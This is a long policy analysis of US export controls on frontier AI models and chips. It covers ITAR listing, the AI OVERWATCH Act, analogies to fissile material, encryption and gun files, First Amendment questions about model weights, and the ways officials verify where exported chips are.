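The developer would first have to register with the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the State Department office that runs ITAR. American manufacturers of defense articles must register even if they export nothing. The annual fee of a few thousand dollars is trivial for such a company. More seriously, the developer would have to give 60 days' notice before selling ownership or control to a foreigner, which could complicate a large investment from the Gulf. The controls would probably apply before a training run finished, because technical data includes information used in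 design and development.

Foreign researchers would then need licenses to see that data. If an engineer on a work visa was born in Shanghai and is now a Canadian citizen, Commerce would treat her as Canadian. The State Department would also treat a release to her as an export to China, which its policy is to deny. A green card would exempt her under both regimes, but applicants from some countries wait years for one. Defense contractors keep foreign staff away from controlled projects. A frontier developer could try the same, but most of its research would depend on the controlled model.

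Sending the weights to Norway would be an export. ITAR lets companies store unclassified technical data abroad without a license if it stays encrypted from sender to recipient, so the developer could probably keep a backup there. But to answer customers' questions, it would have to decrypt the weights on the Norwegian machines. A narrow exemption for sending technical data to a company's own American employees abroad might help if no foreigner could access those machines. A training run in Norway would raise the same problem, because the code would have to leave the United States. ITAR would give the developer a strong reason to move the run to the United States, though it would not forbid doing it in Norway.

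Serving overseas customers would be the hardest part. The State Department could argue that running a listed model for a customer in Paris helps a foreigner use a defense article, which is a service under ITAR. That argument is new, but it doesn't depend on whether a model's answer counts as a release of technology. The developer might then need an approved agreement with each foreign customer. If the department also labeled the model "significant military equipment", the developer, the recipient and the end user would normally have to sign a certificate promising not to pass it on, according to the Legal 500 article. The United States has an exemption for approved companies in Britain and Australia, its partners in the AUKUS defense pact, but most customers are elsewhere.

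A website with hundreds of millions of users could not work this way. The developer would also have to check users in the United States, since a French student in Ohio would count as a foreign person. It would probably withdraw the model from the general public, as Anthropic did in June, and sell it only to organizations that could prove who their users were.

The State Department could avoid this by listing only the weights and exempting use over the internet. The added restrictions would then mostly affect foreign staff and foreign copies. Commerce could control both under the EAR, without the firefighting-helicopter problem, by restoring ECCN 4E091, the weights entry it removed in November.

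### Arms-sale review for chip licenses

Congress is considering a bill that would leave AI chips under the EAR but treat some licenses like arms sales. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. The House text (U.S. Congress, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2025) would require Commerce to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a license for advanced AI chips going to China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries, or to companies headquartered there. Congress could block the license by enacting a joint resolution, and the Senate could use faster procedures taken from a 1976 arms-sales law. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says this is the oversight process "used since 1976 for arms sales".

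The chip bill's notice requirement only partly resembles the one for arms sales. Congress receives notice of arms sales to almost any buyer, but only above a dollar threshold. The chip bill has no minimum and covers only sales to hostile countries, so Commerce would have to notify Congress of a small sale to Alibaba but not of a multibillion-dollar sale to G42 in Abu Dhabi.

Congress would also find it hard to block licenses, because the president can veto a joint resolution and Congress would then usually need two-thirds of both chambers to prevail. In 2019 it passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution. The delay and the disclosure would probably matter more than the power to block. In July 2026 the House committee had to press BIS for figures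 on the H200. Under the bill, it would receive a copy of each application, including the quantity and the buyer.

The certifications that Commerce must send with each application could be a greater obstacle. Officials would have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the Chinese military or intelligence services, even indirectly, and explain how they know this when Chinese law obliges companies to help the security agencies. They would also have to certify that the sale would not harm the American lead in installed computing power. Since any large sale reduces that lead slightly, a strict official might never certify one.

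The House committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The approved version added a tier of chips that Commerce could not license at all. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, endorsed a post saying that the bill would tie the president's hands. Mast answered that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but said, "I advise the opposite."

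Republican Jim Banks, Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four others introduced the Senate version, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), in April. It keeps the 30-day wait, extended to 60 days for notices sent in the summer, but replaces the joint resolution with an outright ban on the strongest chips, starting at a TPP of 21,000. Nvidia's H200, at about 16,000, and AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, are below that line, while Blackwell chips are far above it. The ban also covers chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, that have a TPP of at least 4,800, or as little as 1,600 if their performance density is high enough. This would make it much harder for Nvidia to design another chip that fits under the limit. Both chambers' versions would cancel existing licenses and suspend new ones until the administration sent Congress an AI strategy.

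Both versions cover only chips "designed or marketed for use in data centers". That limit could exempt the graphics cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have been ordering by the million, depending on how officials judge Nvidia's marketing.

The same bills would influence where American companies put their computing power by creating a category of "trusted United States persons", who could equip data centers in most countries without a license under the existing chip rules. To qualify, a company would have to install at least half of its advanced computing power in the United States, and entities from hostile countries could hold no more than 10 percent of the company. The first condition would revive, in a looser form, the AI Diffusion Rule's home-share requirement for cloud companies.

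Mast offered an amendment to the House defense bill in June that combined the joint resolution and the banned tier (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its defense bill without comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Banks got his bill into the Senate version in July. His office's summary lists certification to Congress and an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips, but no power to block a license (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

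By November the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers but had not endorsed the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to include the bill in the final defense package, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed this annual package for half a century, so the bill will probably become law. The negotiators had not yet released the text, so it is unclear whether Congress will be able to block licenses or only receive notice of them.

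### Arguments for treating AI as a strategic asset

The bill's sponsors justify it in military terms. Banks said the United States was in an "AI arms race" with the Chinese Communist Party and that "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Mast told his committee that Nvidia could sell whatever it liked if the chips were only for video games, but the issue was "the future of military warfare".

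Sacks opposed Mast's bill but made a similar argument about a model. In June he defended the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic by saying that the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He had also wanted the president to stay free to sell chips to China, so both positions favor the administration's discretion. A munitions listing would reduce that discretion over China, so someone can believe that a model is a weapon and still prefer to keep it under the EAR.

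*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, compares AI chips to fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by keeping account of this material, because no one can build a bomb without it. The paper argues that they should similarly know where advanced AI chips are and keep them from hostile states and terrorists. The Commerce Department could require such accounting without a munitions listing. The Chip Security Act, another bill in the defense package, would direct the department to require ways to track exported chips.

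### How far the fissile-material comparison holds

Only a few plants can produce fissile material. Advanced chips have a similar bottleneck in Taiwan's factories, but those factories make millions of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, while a training run the size of Grok 4's would need 100,000 H100s for about two months. A government can therefore lose track of a few hundred chips without giving anyone a frontier model, so chip accounting can tolerate more error than nuclear accounting. Chips also lose their value within years, while stolen plutonium remains usable for generations.

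A single chip is harder to detect than nuclear material. Plutonium and enriched uranium emit radiation that port instruments can sometimes pick up, but a server with controlled chips looks like any other server. Inspectors have a better chance of finding a cluster of 100,000 chips, since it needs a large building and as much electricity as a city.

A government can control uranium or an H100 chip by keeping hold of it, because nobody can copy either one. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so weights are more like a bomb's design than its fuel. A government can keep a design secret, but it cannot count the copies after a leak.

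The comparison is weakest on civilian use. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons usually need about 90 percent, so inspectors can measure the difference between fuel and bomb material. AI has no comparable measure, because the same H200 can train a translation model or a military one, and the same weights can repair a company's software or attack it. TPP measures a chip's speed, which doesn't show what the chip is used for.

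The United States also controls reactor fuel exports outside the munitions list. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses them, and the buyer's government normally needs a cooperation agreement with Washington that includes inspections. Someone who takes the comparison with fissile material seriously could therefore argue for a specialized regime that lets a large civilian industry trade under supervision. The agreements with the UAE already resemble such a regime in some ways, though their published terms include no comparable inspections.

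### Objections and replies

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, criticized the June order for stretching export law. It argues that ITAR governs weapons and military hardware, which have identifiable customers and supply chains that officials can inspect, and that a commercial model with hundreds of millions of users "is not a defense article". This is right as a description of the current list, but it does not settle whether the State Department could add such a model, since the statutory test is the military advantage an item gives and many munitions have civilian uses.

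It would be hard to list only models with exceptional hacking ability and exempt ordinary chatbots, as a supporter might propose. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, share one underlying model, so a listing based on the weights would cover both. To tell them apart, officials would have to judge how good Fable 5's safeguards were, which was the point in dispute in June.

Rivals may also catch up before the controls have much effect. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, in The National Law Review, reports that US government evaluators put the best Chinese models months behind the American frontier. Supporters can reply that a few months are valuable if defenders use them to repair software before attackers get similar tools. That justifies a short delay, but ITAR is poorly suited to imposing one. President Trump ordered a review of the munitions list in April 2025, and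 the State Department proposed the resulting changes almost 18 months later. A model could lose its lead long before officials removed it from the list.

Rozenshtein's warning that weight controls would drive away foreign specialists applies more strongly to ITAR because of the rule on past citizenships. Supporters could answer that nuclear laboratories and missile makers do good work with mostly American staff. But those employers face little competition for their engineers from foreign firms doing the same work in the open, whereas an AI researcher who cannot get a license in San Francisco can find a similar job in London or Beijing. The State Department could exempt citizens of allied countries, but this would help the Canadian engineer born in Shanghai only if the exemption ignored her former citizenship.

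Allies could also turn away from American AI. At the G7 summit in June, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would damage the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that supply it. R Street calls the order an effective advertisement for other nations to develop their own AI.

Commercial satellites provide some evidence that a munitions classification can push customers toward foreign suppliers. Congress put them on the munitions list in 1999, after concern that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. European manufacturers began selling satellites advertised as "ITAR-free", and Chinese rockets launched some of them. American companies lost market share, though other causes contributed. In 2013 Congress let the president take most commercial satellites off the list again. Customers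 left even though building a satellite without American parts was expensive. Switching AI models costs less, and in mid-2026 Chinese models already accounted for about 61 percent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a large service that routes requests among models.

The best reply is that buyers accept American conditions when they have no equally good alternative. Many allies fly American F-35 fighters under ITAR even though they resent the restrictions. American chips are in a similar position today because Chinese manufacturers cannot yet supply the world with equivalents, and buyers in Malaysia and the Gulf have mostly accepted Washington's terms. American models are not in that position, because customers can download slightly weaker models for free. The National Law Review article cautions that Chinese models bring legal risks of their own, but listing American models as munitions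 would make buyers more willing to accept those risks.

R Street also argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to inspect. An American user, for example, can forward a model's answer to anyone. This is a serious objection to controlling access, but it does not apply to chips and applies only partly to weights, which a developer can keep in a few guarded data centers.

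Some proposals for government power over frontier models do not rely on export law. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favoritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create such a framework, with standards and a defined process. Unlike ITAR, it could cover a dangerous model's release to Americans, and it would not need to depend on where a researcher was born. The closest bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. Its November 19 draft would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models.

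## Encryption, nuclear secrets and free speech as precedents

Until 1996, the State Department kept most encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, on the US Munitions List. Programmers challenged this under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Their cases are the closest precedents for a license requirement on model weights. The government raised similar questions when it tried to block the publication of a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb and of online files for printing guns.

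### Encryption as a munition

The export controls on encryption dated from the Cold War, when armies and diplomats were its main users and American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. By the early 1990s, banks and software companies needed encryption too. In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve exports of mass-market software with keys of 40 bits or fewer.

An eavesdropper can find an encryption key, which is a string of ones and zeros, by trying every possible string. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer testing 100,000 keys a second would need about four months to try them all, but 250 such computers together would need about 12 hours. A university could therefore break an exported 40-bit key in a day. Each extra bit doubles the work, so searching for a 128-bit key takes about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long.

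In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating him for exporting a munition without a license. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which could be exported without a license, though a disk containing the same text could not. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

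President Clinton moved licensing of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in late 1996. Commerce let companies export somewhat longer keys if they promised to build systems that allowed the authorities to recover the keys, but foreign customers had little reason to want those systems. In January 2000, Commerce let companies sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single review, and let programmers post source code online after notifying the government.

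The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, which let intelligence agencies read messages for some extra years. They did not stop anyone who looked for stronger encryption, because the mathematics was public and foreign programmers could write their own software. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the short keys that the old export rules had encouraged.

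### Bernstein, Karn and Junger

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In June 1992 he sent the State Department its source code and some papers explaining it, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department classified Snuffle as a munition, and he sued, arguing that he was not free to teach or publish his own ideas. In 1996 the federal trial court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (Northern District of California, 1997). A prior restraint blocks speech before it happens, and American courts presume that such government measures are unconstitutional. The court reached the same result in 1997 on the Commerce Department's rules.

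The government appealed and lost two to one in the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, as mathematicians use equations. She described Bernstein's code as "text intended for human understanding, albeit in a specialized language", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. She objected to the licensing system because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and courts could not review their decisions. The Commerce Department normally had to resolve an application within 90 days or refer it to the president, who had no deadline.

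Fletcher's ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she left open the status of object code. According to Internet Library, Judge Myron Bright joined her majority but found merit in the dissent by Judge Thomas Nelson, who thought the basic function of encryption source code was to control a computer.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court never issued a replacement opinion. Lawyers still quote Fletcher's reasoning, but it is not binding precedent.

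The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the source code printed in it. Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government. The judge assumed that the code was speech but found that the department was regulating what the code could do on a computer, not the ideas in it. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, a fairly lenient test under which the government needs an important interest and must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. After licensing moved to the Commerce Department, an appeals court sent the case back without deciding the speech question.

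Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. He lost in the trial court, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the code's practical function matters when a court decides whether the government has good enough reasons to restrict it. The judges did not decide whether the export rules passed that test, because Commerce had just rewritten them. Unlike the Bernstein opinion, this one still binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

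### The hydrogen bomb article

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if a private citizen works it out alone. It stays secret until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

In 1979 the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the explanation together from unclassified reading, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would take away some of the magazine's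 freedom for a time, whereas wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war.

His order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article. No appeals court has decided whether the government may enforce the born-secret rule against people who never had access to classified information.

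The government could not keep the general principle of the bomb secret, because a determined outsider could infer it from public facts. It has protected detailed engineering data more successfully. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium have probably done more than secrecy to limit the number of nuclear states, since a reader of Morland's article could not have built a bomb without those materials.

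### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, posted files in 2013 for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down while it considered whether they were technical data that needed an export license. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times.

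The group sued in 2015. A year later the Fifth Circuit declined to suspend the rules while the case continued. Two of the three judges reasoned that any files posted in the meantime would stay online permanently, even if the government eventually won. The third considered the rules a prior restraint on lawful speech. In 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to allow publication, but a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states.

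The department transferred export control of most civilian guns to Commerce in 2020. BIS does not normally control published material, but it made an exception to keep printable gun files under control. States sued again, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Congress had barred courts from reviewing these decisions under ordinary administrative law. The restriction is therefore still in force, but it has had little effect on the supply of files. The government could put pressure on an identifiable company, but other websites hosted copies and hobbyists abroad designed better guns.

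### Whether weights are speech, a machine or both

Supporters of open-weight models have relied on the encryption cases for several years. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a digital rights group, told the Commerce Department that the department might have to tailor any policy on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

Fletcher's reasoning is hard to extend to weights because nobody reads them. She protected Snuffle because other cryptographers could read it and learn from it. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, would fill more than a billion printed pages, none of which would contain an argument or explanation. An essay on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, treats this difference as decisive because people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights function "solely as machine-readable instructions". *Securing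 the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also concludes that weights should not receive First Amendment protection.

One reply is that researchers do exchange weights to learn from them, by studying how a model represents ideas, looking for hidden flaws and checking other people's results. On this view, weights resemble a large scientific dataset, which can advance human understanding even if nobody reads it line by line. This reply is stronger for a university publishing a model for others to study than for a company copying its product to a data center in São Paulo.

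A second Lawfare essay treats language models as "pure speech" because, unlike models of protein folding or the game Go, they learn from human expression and produce more of it. It would therefore apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The essay still accepts that the government may regulate AI systems.

That argument is harder to make if a model's answers are not speech. One of the first judges to consider the question wrote, "Defendants fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls this conclusion contrary to law and logic. Law professor Peter Salib (2024) takes a position similar to the judge's, arguing that a chatbot can produce opinions that neither its developer nor its user has ever held, so its answers are no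 more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are her parents' speech.

Salib thinks the First Amendment still limits what the government can do, because it gives some protection, though weaker, to tools that help people speak. Courts have long been suspicious of laws that single out such tools, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly accepts that weights and outputs may have some First Amendment protection, even though it does not regard outputs as communication between people.

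Courts could treat model weights as both speech and machine, as the Sixth Circuit treated source code, and would then probably apply intermediate scrutiny. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a 2026 commentary, points out that code may technically be speech, but the government already regulates a lot of speech.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the result would depend on the government's reasons and on how precisely it wrote the rule. Preventing cyberattacks is clearly an important interest. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, as in the withdrawn control on weights, would be easier to challenge in court because it covers some harmless models and misses dangerous ones that developers trained efficiently. A threshold based on tested hacking ability would fit the danger better. But if officials restricted a model because of what it tells people, for instance about making a biological weapon, a court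 might treat the rule as regulating the content of speech and apply strict scrutiny. The government could still win, as it did in 2010, when the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice even though the help consisted of speech.

### When a license becomes a prior restraint

Even if weights were speech, a license requirement for them would not always be a prior restraint. A developer that sends a closed model to one customer in Warsaw is making a private sale, and officials can say they are regulating trade. Requiring a license to post the same file for everyone looks much more like the requirement Bernstein faced, and it would also stop Americans from receiving the file.

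The question rarely arises under current law because the EAR exclude published technology and software. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order describes that exclusion, and a similar one for "informational materials" in sanctions law, as ways of writing First Amendment values into the rules. The question would arise more often if BIS removed large models from the exclusion, as it did with gun files.

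A rule that also covered research papers on training methods would be much harder to defend. Papers are speech by any test, so the government would have to justify the rule as Warren justified his order against *The Progressive*, by showing that publication would cause grave and immediate harm. The born-secret rule is therefore a poor model for AI, since it would let officials classify a university researcher's discovery before she had told anyone about it.

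### Vagle's proposal for a license with speech protections

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests that the government should not wait for courts to settle whether weights are speech, and argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. The newsletter Dog Shirt Daily, which summarizes his article in *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, reports that he regards export control as the only realistic tool the government currently has for regulating open-weight models, but worries that it lets officials restrict models with few checks.

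Vagle thinks a court case would be bad whoever won it. If the government lost, it could not regulate the release of weights in the near term, and Congress might lose interest in writing a better law. If the government won, officials would have largely unchecked power over which models companies may publish.

The Bernstein panel's opinion, though withdrawn, suggests what the protections would have to be. Officials could delay publication only for a short, fixed period, a court would have to hear an appeal quickly, and the government would have to prove that the restriction was necessary. Officials would also need clear criteria for refusing a license. For example, a developer might submit a model 30 days before publishing its weights, giving officials that time to test whether it helped attackers significantly more than existing models did. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could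 publish. If they refused a license, they would have to persuade a judge within a few weeks.

FindLaw's commentary *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) noted that courts almost never reviewed licensing decisions unless an exporter claimed that officials had violated a constitutional right. ECRA still exempts BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review. Commerce kept the power to reimpose its June order on Anthropic without stating criteria or offering a hearing. BIS could adopt deadlines and criteria on its own, but only Congress could open its decisions to full judicial review.

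People who believe weights are not speech can object that these protections would slow the government down for no constitutional reason. Speed matters because publication cannot be undone. The protections could also help developers argue in other cases that weights are speech, although Congress could state in the law that it was taking no position on the question.

People who consider model weights pure speech can object that a fair procedure does not justify censorship. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. Procedure was not the issue, since the newspapers had received a very quick hearing.

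A practical objection is that judges may be unable to decide such cases well in a few weeks. Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about whether a reported bypass gave attackers anything new, although both had technical staff and access to the model. A judge would have to settle a dispute like that by weighing competing experts, some giving classified evidence. If the government must prove its case, judges will often allow publication when the evidence is unclear. But without review by someone outside the agency, the agency would always prevail in unclear cases, and a company that had annoyed the administration would have no protection against restrictions imposed on a pretext.

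### How easily someone could recreate the controlled item

The older controls mostly failed because outsiders could recreate what the government was trying to protect. Closed weights are different in this respect.

| Controlled item | How an outsider could get an equivalent | What the holder still needs to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption program | Write one from published mathematics | An ordinary computer |
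| General principle of the hydrogen bomb | Infer it from public sources | Fissile material and a weapons industry |
| Gun file | Design one with ordinary software | A 3D printer and a few other parts |
| Closed frontier weights | Train a similar model, which for one of Grok 4's size takes 100,000 H100s at least two months | Supporting software and a server with AI chips |
| Published weights | Download them | Anything from a home graphics processor to several servers |

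Bernstein wrote Snuffle by himself, and a foreign programmer could have done the same. Nobody can rebuild a frontier model's weights from a description of the model, so a developer that guards the file well can keep it to itself. Export controls on weights also wouldn't have to work forever, because a stolen model loses much of its value when better ones appear, whereas breaking the encryption rules once was enough to put PGP abroad for good. Distillation and open-weight competitors make controls on weights less effective, because a rival can get a similar model without obtaining the file.

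Encryption is also a weaker comparison because its main use is defensive. Restricting it exposed honest users' messages and gave the government access to some of its adversaries' messages. A frontier model can find software flaws for defenders or attackers, so controlling its weights could prevent more harm than the encryption rules did, though it would also keep the model from some defenders.

The nuclear comparison understates the danger of leaked model weights. A stolen bomb design is useless without fissile material, but stolen weights can run on chips that companies and governments around the world already own.

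Gun files are the closest precedent for open weights. Both are useful mainly to machines, and controls imposed after publication come too late. BIS's rule for gun files would also be the easiest to adapt to published weights. However, a gun file can only produce a gun part, while a language model produces text on almost any subject, so a court that accepted the gun rule could still find that a similar rule for weights restricts far more speech.

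## How a government can find out where a model is trained

A license requirement for chips in Johor or São Paulo works only if officials can find out where the chips are and who is using them. BIS knows what an exporter declared when the chips left the United States. To learn what happened to them afterward, it depends on paperwork, visits, informants and, increasingly, information from the chips themselves.

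### Export records and customer checks

Exporters file the details of controlled shipments in a government database that BIS and customs officers can search. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor could use these records. The auditor would pick a random sample of chips, compare the license with the invoice and the buyer's statement of use, then check these documents against the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log.

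They rate this method's effectiveness as low, partly because people can forge documents. Export filings also show only what a customer has bought over the years, which may differ from what it still has. BIS's general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. A program for approved data centers required both logs and twice-yearly reports, but BIS abolished it in November 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

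Chips are hardest to trace after they are resold. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server manufacturers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does unless Nvidia had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. The resellers are also liable under US law, but BIS would often need a foreign government's help to inspect their records.

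The November rule on rented computing power makes sellers ask how a foreign data center checks its customers. Good checks use corporate filings to find hidden owners, but they cover a customer only at the time of sale. Katten advises data center operators to write audit and termination rights into their contracts and to track each customer group's computing power across linked sites. An operator that did so would know far more than BIS does about who is training what.

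### Visits by export officers

BIS made 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the checks.

BIS had very few of these officers. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives 12 in June 2025, while a U.S. House of Representatives (2026) text counts 11 that year and dozens of countries with no assigned officer. Twelve officers would have averaged about 135 checks each that year, across every kind of controlled product. BIS has posted officers in cities such as Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul and Frankfurt, and one officer reportedly covered all of Southeast Asia for years.

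In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. He also asked for the whole enforcement unit to grow from 299 positions to 669 (Kessler 2026). Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the full budget request would be enough, and suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work.

An inspector who visits a data center compares serial numbers with BIS's records and tests a sample of the machines. Prosecutors in a 2026 smuggling case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of whoever guides the visit and confirming that the servers run. Video inspections cost less, but software can now fake a live video. An inspector can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unscripted, such as opening a particular rack.

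Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within a day or two. If 5 percent of a site's chips are missing, 59 random requests have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, because the chance that all 59 chips are still there is 0.95 to the 59th power, or about 5 percent. The number of requests needed hardly depends on the size of the site. They expect the requests to add little to ordinary maintenance, since data centers already replace about 0.45 percent of such chips a year. That holds for a site with 100,000 chips, which replaces about 450 a year, but a site with 10,000 replaces only 45, so 59 requests would more than double its replacement work.

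### Informants and prosecutions

Employees often know things that an inspector would miss. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would give people who report chip smuggling a share of the resulting fines. Outside researchers also find cases. In September, the nonprofit C4ADS (2026) published an investigation of how restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including who owned one company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

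US prosecutors brought several large cases in 2025 and 2026. The table gives the position when officials announced each case.

| Announced | Defendants | Scale | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two people in California | Tens of millions of dollars of AI chips | Charged |
| November 2025 | Four people, in Florida | About 400 Nvidia A100s, plus attempts to export newer chips | Indicted |
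| December 2025 | A Texas company, its owner and two others | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Company and owner pleaded guilty; the others charged |
| March 2026 | Three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro | Billions of dollars of servers | Indicted |
| October 2026 | One man | More than $300 million of servers | Arrested |

BIS calls the Super Micro case the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports the October arrest. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is also under criminal investigation in the United States.

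Penalties for export violations of all kinds rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The rise is weak evidence about AI chips, because the largest recent settlements were over other products. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* lists $252 million from Applied Materials over chipmaking machines and $95 million from Cadence over chip design software.

Prosecution is also a poor way to stop a particular training run because it comes late. An investigation can easily take a year, whereas 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. By the time anyone is arrested, the developer may have finished its model and copied the weights elsewhere. A prosecution can still deter the next buyer and may reveal a network of resellers.

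### Satellite images and electricity use

Very large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates data center capacity partly by identifying cooling equipment in satellite images, since this equipment has to remove nearly all the heat the chips produce. Building permits and power contracts provide a check on the estimate.

At the New Carlisle site's ratio of power to computing, 100,000 H100s need about 160 megawatts. A building that uses that much power needs a substation and large cooling units, which an analyst can see in satellite images during construction, months before training starts. But a site at the November rule's threshold uses little more than one megawatt and could fit in part of an ordinary office block or warehouse.

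Images also cannot show whether a building's chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Electricity data can help a little. Chips that train a model together all compute at the same time and then exchange results, so a site's demand may swing by many megawatts within seconds, which is unusual for other kinds of work. The local utility could notice this, although operators often smooth the swings with batteries to protect the grid. BIS would need the host government's cooperation to see the utility's data.

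### Timing a chip's reply

Modern AI chips can help prove where they are. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a method based on how long a message takes to reach the chip and return.

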